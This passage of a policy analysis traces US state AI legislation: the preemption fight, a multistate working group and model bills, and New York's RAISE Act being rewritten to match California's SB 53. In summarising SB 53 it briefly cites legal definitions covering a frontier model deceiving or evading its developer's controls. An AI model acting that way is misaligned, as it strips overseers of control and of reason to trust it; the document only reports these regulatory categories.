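Many state legislators care less about the value of experiments than about the fact that Congress has not acted. A state senator argues in the New York State Senate's *Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* that the choice is between state laws and "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". Williams and Winters say their organizations have been asking Congress for a comprehensive privacy law for more than 25 years, and they see no reason to expect better on AI. EPIC did not consider the White House framework of March 2026 a substitute either, calling it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC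 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

"Zero" is an exaggeration. General laws on fraud and discrimination apply to companies that use AI, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to share AI-generated intimate images of someone without consent. But the argument is sound for frontier safety and companion chatbots, where removing the state laws today would leave few specific duties. It would be much weaker if Congress passed a strong statute, and EPIC largely accepts this. Keith reports Butler's view that a strong enough federal law could supply the common standard, with courts setting aside only state rules that directly conflict with it.

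State lawmakers made this argument to Congress in a June 16, 2026, letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. The letter opposed a House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It had 203 signers from 42 states: 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The group had organized a similar letter against the ten-year moratorium a year earlier. That letter had 260 signers, 130 of them Republicans, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Only 51 people signed both, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress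 to reject AI preemption proposal*, so the opposition extends well beyond one group of lawmakers.

The 2026 letter's signers complained that the draft would override state laws without replacing them with a federal framework. This was only partly true, since the draft required the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. The complaint applies better to the other laws the signers feared losing, such as those on training models with copyrighted works. They also warned that companies would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws that Congress never meant to remove.

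The letter's appeal to "laboratories of democracy" is less convincing, because the draft took away states' rules on AI development, where experiments are hardest to contain, but let them keep their rules on its use, where containment is easiest. The signers argued more convincingly that the line between development and use is unclear and that companies would exploit that ambiguity.

Doug Fiefia of Utah, a former Google employee, was among the Republican signers. The White House had helped to stop his frontier AI bill, HB 286, but he went on to beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On the December panel he objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He proposed that states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles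 catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Fiefia would leave the risks that no state can contain to the federal government, which largely answers the complaint that state experiments spill over into other states. He would also leave it much of what HB 286 covered, yet he plans to reintroduce that bill. These positions are consistent if states are to regulate only until Congress does, and he does explain state action as a response to federal inaction. He told the panel he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year.

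Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who also signed, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it takes too long. She said states notice problems first and can act on them quickly. She has sponsored a bill requiring chatbot safeguards against content that encourages self-harm or violence. Angela Paxton of Texas, who did not sign, defends state laws as a stopgap because having no regulation would be "the wild west".

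### The charge of pretext

The most hostile argument is that companies complaining of a patchwork really object to being regulated. Butler dates the complaint in tech policy to California's 2020 privacy law, and Boondoggle notes that tobacco companies used it earlier to get states to override city smoking bans. Rubenstein calls the patchwork "partly self-inflicted", because the industry's lobbying against federal rules gives states a reason to write their own. Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* adds that tech lobbyists helped spread the differing state privacy bills.

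If the charge is true, trade groups would be expected to oppose state laws that match as readily as laws that differ. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, is a good test. It closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports.

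But their main target was the largest difference, the requirement for outside audits, which is the focus of CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls it "misleading" to describe the bill as aligned with California and New York, because it went further than either. A critic quoted in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* complained that the bill broke with the principle of "three states all following the same framework". These objections are all consistent with sincerely wanting uniform rules.

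Other objections had nothing to do with uniformity. The trade groups said that no certified auditors or agreed methods existed, which would be equally a problem under a single federal audit rule. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) also called the phrase "meaningful human oversight" too vague, although SB 53 uses the same words. The Consumer Technology Association complained that Illinois was rushing the bill through at the end of the session and warned that the bill would probably lower the state's place in the association's innovation rankings. Similarly, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for federal policy instead, at a time when no state had a frontier-safety law for the bill to conflict with.

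By 2026 OpenAI had changed its position, and both it and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirements. In Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company still wanted national standards, but that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". Requests from Anthropic and others shaped the final amendments, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

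The charge of pretext therefore fits some of the trade groups' arguments but not these two developers, at least in Illinois. A bad motive also doesn't make the objection false, because a startup facing four definitions of a chatbot has the same problem whoever complains about it. Illinois legislators evidently see some value in uniformity, since SB 315 also bars the state's cities and counties from regulating AI.

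## The case for alignment by the states: working groups and model bills

Some state legislators accept the industry's complaint about differing laws but reject its remedy. They think the states can remove the costly differences themselves and still keep the power to regulate. The best-known advocate of this position is James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut. In Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, he said lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" that the tech industry dislikes a patchwork. He proposed that states agree on common concepts and definitions early, then tailor the rest to local needs. For example, if every state defines an AI "developer" the same way, a company only has to work out once whether it is one.

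### How states can make their laws match

States have several ways to do this, and some bind them much more than others.

An informal working group is the loosest way for states to align their laws. Legislators from different states meet, trade drafts and tell each other which bills passed and why, without committing to file any bill.

A model bill gives state legislators a shared text to start from. A sponsor in each state introduces it, and each copy then goes before that state's own committees, lobbyists and governor. Any legislature can change any word, so bills that begin alike can end up quite different.

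A uniform act is a model bill drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint. Since 1892, the commission has drafted laws for all the states to enact. The best known is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings in nearly the whole country. The commissioners usually spend years on a draft, publish official comments on it and urge their own states to pass it unchanged, but legislatures can amend or ignore it.

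An interstate compact binds states much more tightly, because it is a contract between them as well as a statute in each. Nurses, for example, can work across state lines under a compact whose members honor one another's licenses. A member cannot change a compact on its own, though it can leave on the terms the compact sets. Some compacts also need Congress's consent, mainly those that would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense.

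A compliance clause lets a company satisfy a state's law by complying with another law instead. The two laws can stay different, but the company does the work only once. A state can write such a clause without anyone else's agreement, but it then depends on the other law not being weakened. A state can also amend its own law to follow another state's, as New York did when it rewrote the RAISE Act.

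| Instrument | Can one state change the rules alone? | Use in AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Yes, since members agree to nothing binding | Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, from 2023 |
| Model bill | Yes, at any stage | Bills on consequential decisions, regulatory relief and other subjects |
| Uniform act | Yes, though the drafters discourage it | Not the source of the laws described below |
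| Interstate compact | No, but it can withdraw | Not the source of the laws described below |
| Compliance clause | Yes, by repealing it | A limited exemption in Colorado's 2026 law |

The Colorado exemption covers certain entities that already comply with other legal obligations, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking site. It spares some businesses overlapping duties, but it is much narrower than a general rule that compliance in one state counts in another.

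### The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

The main attempt at alignment grew out of privacy law and used the two weakest instruments, a working group and a model bill. Maroney helped write Connecticut's 2022 privacy act, and while doing so he began talking to Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator who was working on Colorado's. In *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), a report from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, Maroney said legislators tend to get stuck in their "own state silo". He wanted them to share expertise and strategies for passing bills, and to check that companies could comply.

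Maroney described his plan for an AI group in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) convened the meetings and handled the administration. By October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states (FPF, 2024). Only Indiana, Alabama and North Dakota had not taken part, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024).

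These numbers reflect interest more than agreement, since any state legislator, official or staff member could join. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and staff, and nobody was allowed to reveal who had said what. Maroney chaired a steering committee of ten legislators, three of them Republicans, and one California privacy regulator.

Future of Privacy Forum's question-and-answer page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, explains that the group did not aim to advance specific proposals, though members might release model bills on their own initiative. The group did not endorse model bills, and a bill from one member did not imply endorsement by the others.

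In December 2024 Maroney said the group itself would unveil a model bill the next month, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024). In an open letter published by IAPP, more than 60 lawmakers from 32 states promised draft models but repeated that nobody had endorsed them. The disclaimer helped legislators with different views stay in one group, but it also meant that no member had committed to filing or defending the drafts.

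The group took public comments on January 27, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025) lists two texts for discussion: a "High-Risk AI" framework based on drafts by Maroney and Rodriguez, and a Texas bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee. The Consumer Federation of America, which testified, complained that the "vast majority" of the invited speakers came from industry and wanted weaker bills. But the program lists only eight companies and trade groups among the fifteen speakers.

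A uniform law could be narrow or broad, and the testimony showed disagreement over which it should be. Bethany Abbate, speaking for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for uniform definitions of terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision", and objected that some bills added new categories of company, "distributor" and "integrator". She also asked for narrower definitions, including one that would limit algorithmic discrimination to measurable harm (Abbate, 2025, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*). EPIC (2025) asked the same lawmakers for broad definitions without loopholes and a right for individuals to sue.

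FPF withdrew from the working group within a month. Critics of state AI laws had accused it of importing European-style regulation, and an op-ed had pointed to its federal grants. In a statement on February 25, its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that FPF was promoting European rules. He said that the grants had not paid for the working group and that more than 90 percent of FPF's funding came from the private sector. He said FPF was leaving because it did not want misperceptions about the working group to affect the rest of its work.

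The attacks continued after it left. On April 7 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky demanding information about the grants. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls FPF "a key player" in creating the Texas bill, without describing what it did. Polonetsky had already denied any role, saying that Capriglione wrote the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Capriglione could have picked up ideas from other members of the group even if FPF drafted none of the bill, so knowing who wrote it would not show how much the group influenced him.

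Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum on September 26, 2025. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* describes it as a fresh start for legislators. Like the old group, it has closed discussions and a steering committee of legislators, but attendance is by invitation. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, says it focuses on "knowledge building rather than outcomes". This focus makes the forum less exposed to the charge that ended FPF's involvement, but also less useful for aligning laws.

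### One template in four states

The template began as Maroney's bill, Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024. He wrote it with help from the working group, whose members wanted to avoid a patchwork, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). The bill regulated consequential decisions and set duties for both developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them on people. The version he prepared for 2025 required both to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. It also required them to disclose information about their systems, assess the systems' impact and adopt risk management policies. If a system contributed to a decision against someone, that person would get an explanation and a chance to appeal.

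The Connecticut Senate passed the 2024 bill, but it stalled in the House when Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. Colorado enacted its own version first.

Rodriguez modeled Colorado's 2024 act on Maroney's bill and kept its central duty of reasonable care. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* (2024) said his signing statement read more like a veto notice. Polis made the patchwork objection himself, warning that differing state rules could hold back innovation and competition. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect for some time and could be improved before then. Other legislators were therefore copying a text that he expected to change.

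After a delay, Colorado replaced the act with SB 189 in May 2026. Businesses had criticized the act's broad risk management and impact assessment duties (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and xAI had sued to block it. The new law drops the general duty of care, according to the National Law Review. It applies where automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, requires documentation and notices, and gives consumers certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored the original act, also sponsored the replacement.

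In Connecticut, Maroney tried again in 2025 and promised to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill". According to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025), his bill copied Colorado's exemptions for ordinary software such as calculators and spellcheckers, and limited liability to a system's intended and contracted uses, as Colorado's does. He also dropped criminal justice remedies from the list of consequential decisions.

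Even so, he made several changes. He added duties for "integrators", companies that build an AI system into a product, and for developers of general-purpose AI. He required companies to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers. He also narrowed the test for when the law applies, from whether the AI assisted in making a decision, as in Colorado, to whether it altered the outcome. Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score, and a loan officer reads the score but would have refused the loan anyway. Colorado's rules could apply to that decision, while Connecticut's would not. The narrower test might have pleased industry, but it gave a national lender two tests to apply.

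Despite the changes, industry lobbyists and Lamont opposed the bill at a hearing, MLex reported, and it did not become law. Lamont feared that regulation would stifle innovation and drive startups to other states.

He signed a successor, SB 5, on May 27, 2026. SB 5 keeps only employment from the template's broad list of decisions. Its other main parts cover companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, and whistleblower protections at large frontier developers. The law is significant, but most of it comes from other kinds of legislation. Its part on automated decisions gives no rights to a person refused a mortgage by an algorithm, one of Maroney's examples of the problem in 2024.

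Virginia's HB 2094 drew on both Colorado's act and the working group's model bill, according to the National Law Review. Its sponsors kept the duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Legislators removed the original version's duties for integrators at about the time that Maroney was adding such duties to his Connecticut bill, which was based on the same template.

The legislature passed the bill in February 2025. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called it "full of loopholes", but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, thought it went too far and vetoed it in March. According to Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025), he was concerned about its effect on innovation, and Polis had similar reservations in Colorado.

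In Texas, Capriglione released his first draft in October 2024. It resembled Colorado's act and targeted algorithmic discrimination, but it also imposed duties on "distributors" and proposed a state AI council with power to make rules. Abbate welcomed how closely the draft followed Colorado's definitions but objected to both additions.

For private companies, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which passed in June 2025, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI for specified harmful purposes, such as encouraging someone to commit a crime or discriminating unlawfully. The discrimination prohibition covers only intentional discrimination, so it would not apply if an employer's screening software accidentally rejected older applicants at a higher rate. In that case, compliance with Colorado's original act would have depended on whether the employer took reasonable care.

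The National Law Review links the change to President Trump's January 2025 order favoring deregulation, which came a month after Capriglione introduced the bill. The timing fits, but Capriglione also held local hearings on Texans' concerns, and industry had objected to several provisions, so federal pressure was probably only part of the reason.

### Why the template failed

The template spread for a while. In the first weeks of 2025, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) counted 11 bills of this type in seven states. But none of the four states above now has the original set of duties in force. Colorado and Connecticut have narrower laws, Texas has a law based on intent, and Virginia has no law of this kind.

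The bills failed or shrank because governors and businesses objected to the duties that the copies had in common. The differences between the copies would have annoyed a national company, but they did not cause these outcomes. Bringing Connecticut's bill closer to Colorado's did not address Lamont's objection, because he did not want those duties in either form. Industry also wanted consistency, but it would not accept broad liability in exchange.

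Maroney's coalition also lacked the people it needed for this problem. Its legislators could share drafts across 45 states, but the obstacle in Connecticut and Virginia was the governor, and nobody on the steering committee represented one. Lamont had good reason to hold out while few other states had acted, because a governor who worries about startups leaving will find a shared law much more attractive once most competing states have it than when asked to be the second to adopt it.

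Colorado's early start made this worse, even though it gave other states an enacted law to copy and let sponsors there say they were not alone. Colorado kept reconsidering the law before anyone had to comply with it, so other states had no evidence that its duties worked and good reason to doubt that they would last.

The change of administration in Washington did further damage by making a shared text on algorithmic discrimination look partisan, giving critics in Congress more power and leaving the group without its convener. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Lamont first threatened a veto and Polis expressed reservations in 2024, when Biden was still president.

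A more binding instrument, such as an interstate compact, would probably not have saved the template. A compact would have prevented Colorado from rewriting its law alone, but Polis and Lamont were unlikely to commit their states to duties they already doubted. If they had, the member states would have been stuck with an untested text. Less binding instruments at least let a state undo a mistake, if Colorado's original act was one.

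Brennen found that both parties passed chatbot laws in 2026, and that these laws spread much faster than the template did. Protecting children from chatbots had support that preventing algorithmic discrimination lacked. The resulting laws still define a chatbot differently. A working group can help legislators who already want similar rules write them in similar words, but it is much less able to make legislators want the rules.

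Some of the group's common vocabulary survived. Colorado's new law still regulates "developers" and "deployers" and concerns "consequential decisions". The effort partly achieved the modest aim that Maroney stated in 2023, which was to align definitions. A company can reuse some of its legal analysis from state to state, but it has to learn a new set of duties in each.

### Rival model bills

Model text also came from outside Maroney's group. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, finalized its *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* in August 2024. The act would set up an AI policy office under the state attorney general. The office would look for rules that hold back AI and for gaps where existing law cannot deal with a concrete harm. It would also run a "learning laboratory", in which selected companies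 could sign agreements for temporary relief, such as lower fines or more time to fix a violation. Each agreement would last up to 12 months and could be extended once for the same length of time.

If every state adopted ALEC's act, state laws would align at a very low level of regulation, with few new AI duties for businesses beyond the conditions they accepted in return for relief. The office must consult similar bodies in other states, but the act has no clause for one state to honor relief granted by another, so companies would still have to apply in each state.

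The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that wants AI companies to disclose more, was working with legislators on 11 bills in six states in February 2025, according to its *Legislative update* (2025). A group active in several legislatures can carry ideas and wording between them even without a single model act.

Future Caucus, a nonprofit that works with young legislators of both parties, has a twelve-member National Task Force on State AI Policy. Its announcement, *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*, describes plans for public hearings and closed briefings with experts. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, said in the announcement that members would address AI policy "without partisan gridlock". The task force resembles the working group more than ALEC because its stated plans center on learning and shared policy ideas. It is also far smaller, so its members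 would have to persuade many colleagues before their work aligned any laws.

These organizations disagree about what the common rules should be. If each succeeded in a different group of states, the country would have fewer versions of AI law than states, but the versions would differ more from one another. A national company might prefer that to fifty slightly different laws, depending on whether it could meet the strictest version everywhere.

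### How much legislators copy

Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University measured some of this copying in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025). They analyzed 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, of which 1,564 were state bills, including those from Washington, D.C., and 240 were federal.

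They compared the bills with three model texts: ALEC's act, a bill reportedly promoted by the human resources software company Workday, and the Online Civil Rights Act from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A program split each text into sentences, ignored those shorter than ten words, and scored how closely the rest matched based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into another. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

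| Model text | Highly similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4 percent, closely matched any of the three models. Most of the bills were on other subjects, such as deepfakes or task forces, so the overall rate understates how common copying was among bills on the subjects the models covered. The researchers put 319 bills in a category on consumer protection and system regulation. Even if all 21 matches with the Lawyers' Committee and Workday texts fell in that category, they would make up only about 7 percent of it.

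The three models also reached different legislatures. Five of the 12 bills close to the Lawyers' Committee text were in Congress, while all of those close to Workday's were in state legislatures. The four bills close to ALEC's came from states where no bill matched either of the other two models. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches in 2025, although they had data for only part of that year.

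A 2024 investigation by The Record, a news site, found similarities between Workday's bill and six state bills. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed its findings, but Connecticut's SB 2 did not reach their threshold of ten matches. That is evidence against Maroney simply copying Workday's bill, though he could have borrowed ideas or a few sentences without reaching the threshold.

The method probably misses some copying. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so they might not detect a bill that began as a copy and changed in committee. They also cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around their AI keywords, keeping 23 percent of the text on average. Comprehensive bills tend to be long, so this step could hide matches in the kind of bill that model texts are meant to produce. The method would also miss bills that restate a model's ideas in new words.

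Most importantly for the working group, Pham and colleagues did not test how many bills copied Colorado's act or the group's own framework. MultiState compared the texts side by side and found that Maroney's 2025 bill took several provisions from Colorado's act. Few bills copied the three outside models, but legislatures could still be copying each other much more often. Pham and colleagues' method could measure that if someone ran it with Colorado's act as the model.

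## How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten to match California's SB 53

Governors blocked or diluted the template that Maroney's working group shared, but on frontier AI safety, New York's governor aligned her state's law with California's. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before any state had enacted a law on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 that September. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then signed the New York bill on the condition that legislators replace most of its text with California's. All the drafts are public, so anyone can check what New York gave up to match California and what it kept.

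### What SB 53 requires

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier-safety bill, in 2024 and then convened a working group to recommend a new approach. A State Assembly committee analysis described the bill that followed, SB 53, as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

Most of the duties in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;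 or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). California lets the company choose its own safety thresholds and safeguards, but the company must then comply with what it has published, and the state can seek a fine if it doesn't. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

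Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

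Some of the risk comes from models that a company uses without releasing them. Large developers therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The other two kinds are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic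 risk.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of these incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

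The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation of the publication and reporting rules. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

Finally, SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Doing so counts as complying with the state's incident rules, and breaking the federal standard violates state law. This is a compliance clause of the kind described above, but it is narrow because no federal rule can replace the published framework or the whistleblower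 protections in this way.

### The bill New York passed in June 2025

RAISE was originally much closer to SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists the main features of SB 1047, including annual outside audits, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines based on the cost of the computing used in training. The first printed version of RAISE, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had all four and also protected employees who reported dangers. Its fines could reach 5 percent of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. For a company that had spent $1 billion on computing, those maximums would be $50 million and $150 million.

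The final law, like California's, requires no audits, but legislators had already dropped them, along with the employee protections, before they passed the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes both removals to Hochul's later amendment, apparently because the firm compared her text with the March version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly places the removal of the audits earlier.

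The version that both chambers passed in June, which the New York State Senate published as *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers based on how much they spent on training. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The bill set no period for this spending, although Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes it as annual. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model that took more than $5 million of computing to make by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one to give it similar abilities.

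Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. State officials could demand a copy with almost no redactions. The developer also had to keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and to adopt "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk.

Besides requiring disclosure, the bill at that point barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. The provision, usually called a ban on release, also covered a developer's own use of a model for anything other than developing it, testing models or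 complying with the law.

The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a deployment and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The case for the release bar is that it didn't depend on a company's own promises. A developer with a lax protocol would still have broken the law by releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. But the bill never defined "unreasonable", and nobody has an agreed way to measure the chance that a model will contribute to a hundred deaths. A company could have learned only from a judge, perhaps after the release, that it had accepted too much risk. A developer might have responded by testing more carefully, or by holding back models that were in fact safe.

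### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), the governor signs the original, and legislative leaders then introduce the agreed changes. No rule forces the legislature to pass the second bill, but no legislature has tried to back out of such a deal. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

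This gives the governor considerable power over wording, because sponsors who refuse her changes risk a veto after the legislature has finished debating the bill. It also gave Hochul six months to act on RAISE, during which California enacted SB 53. New York therefore had an enacted frontier law to copy in December, which it had not had in June, and the largest developers would have to comply with that law from January whatever New York did.

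That month Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Industry had also been lobbying against the bill. In the governor's announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Bores said supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Bores supported the bill, and his statement doesn't identify the companies or what they asked for. Trump had also signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11, and Bores counted it as a second attempt to stop RAISE.

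Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the June bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism fits the release bar, but the fines and the 72-hour deadline were already specific, so the memo explains only some of her changes.

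The compromise took California's text as its base and added several New York provisions. The chapter amendment, S 8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one. New York's legislature even copied from California's statement of purpose, listing "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI.

New York's drafters also copied at least one cross-reference that now points to the wrong section. California put the duty to submit internal-use summaries in its transparency section, and a later clause that keeps those summaries out of public records refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section but didn't update the reference in the confidentiality clause. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it, but the error suggests that the drafters worked closely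 from California's text.

The amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It moved the law's effective date to January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it was signed. On a plain reading, the June text, including its release bar, was in force for the eight days before the amendment replaced it.

### The three texts compared

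In the middle column, each entry begins with what the amendment did to the June bill.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Weakened: full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue. Added: lighter duties for other frontier developers | Same thresholds as amended RAISE |
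| Framework | Published safety protocol, repeatable test records, "appropriate safeguards" | Removed: test records and safeguards duty. Added: ten required topics, a report on each new model, summaries on internal use | Same ten topics and reports |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | Kept: 72 hours. Weakened: fewer events count. Added: 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
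| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Weakened: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Removed: court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Release bar | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Removed | None |
| Audits | None (dropped before passage) | No change | None |
| Whistleblowers | No protections (dropped before passage) | No change | Protection from retaliation; anonymous reporting channel at large developers |
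| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Added: office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | None; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Registration and fees | None | Added: disclosure statement at least every two years, a share of the office's costs, $1,000 a day for not filing | None |

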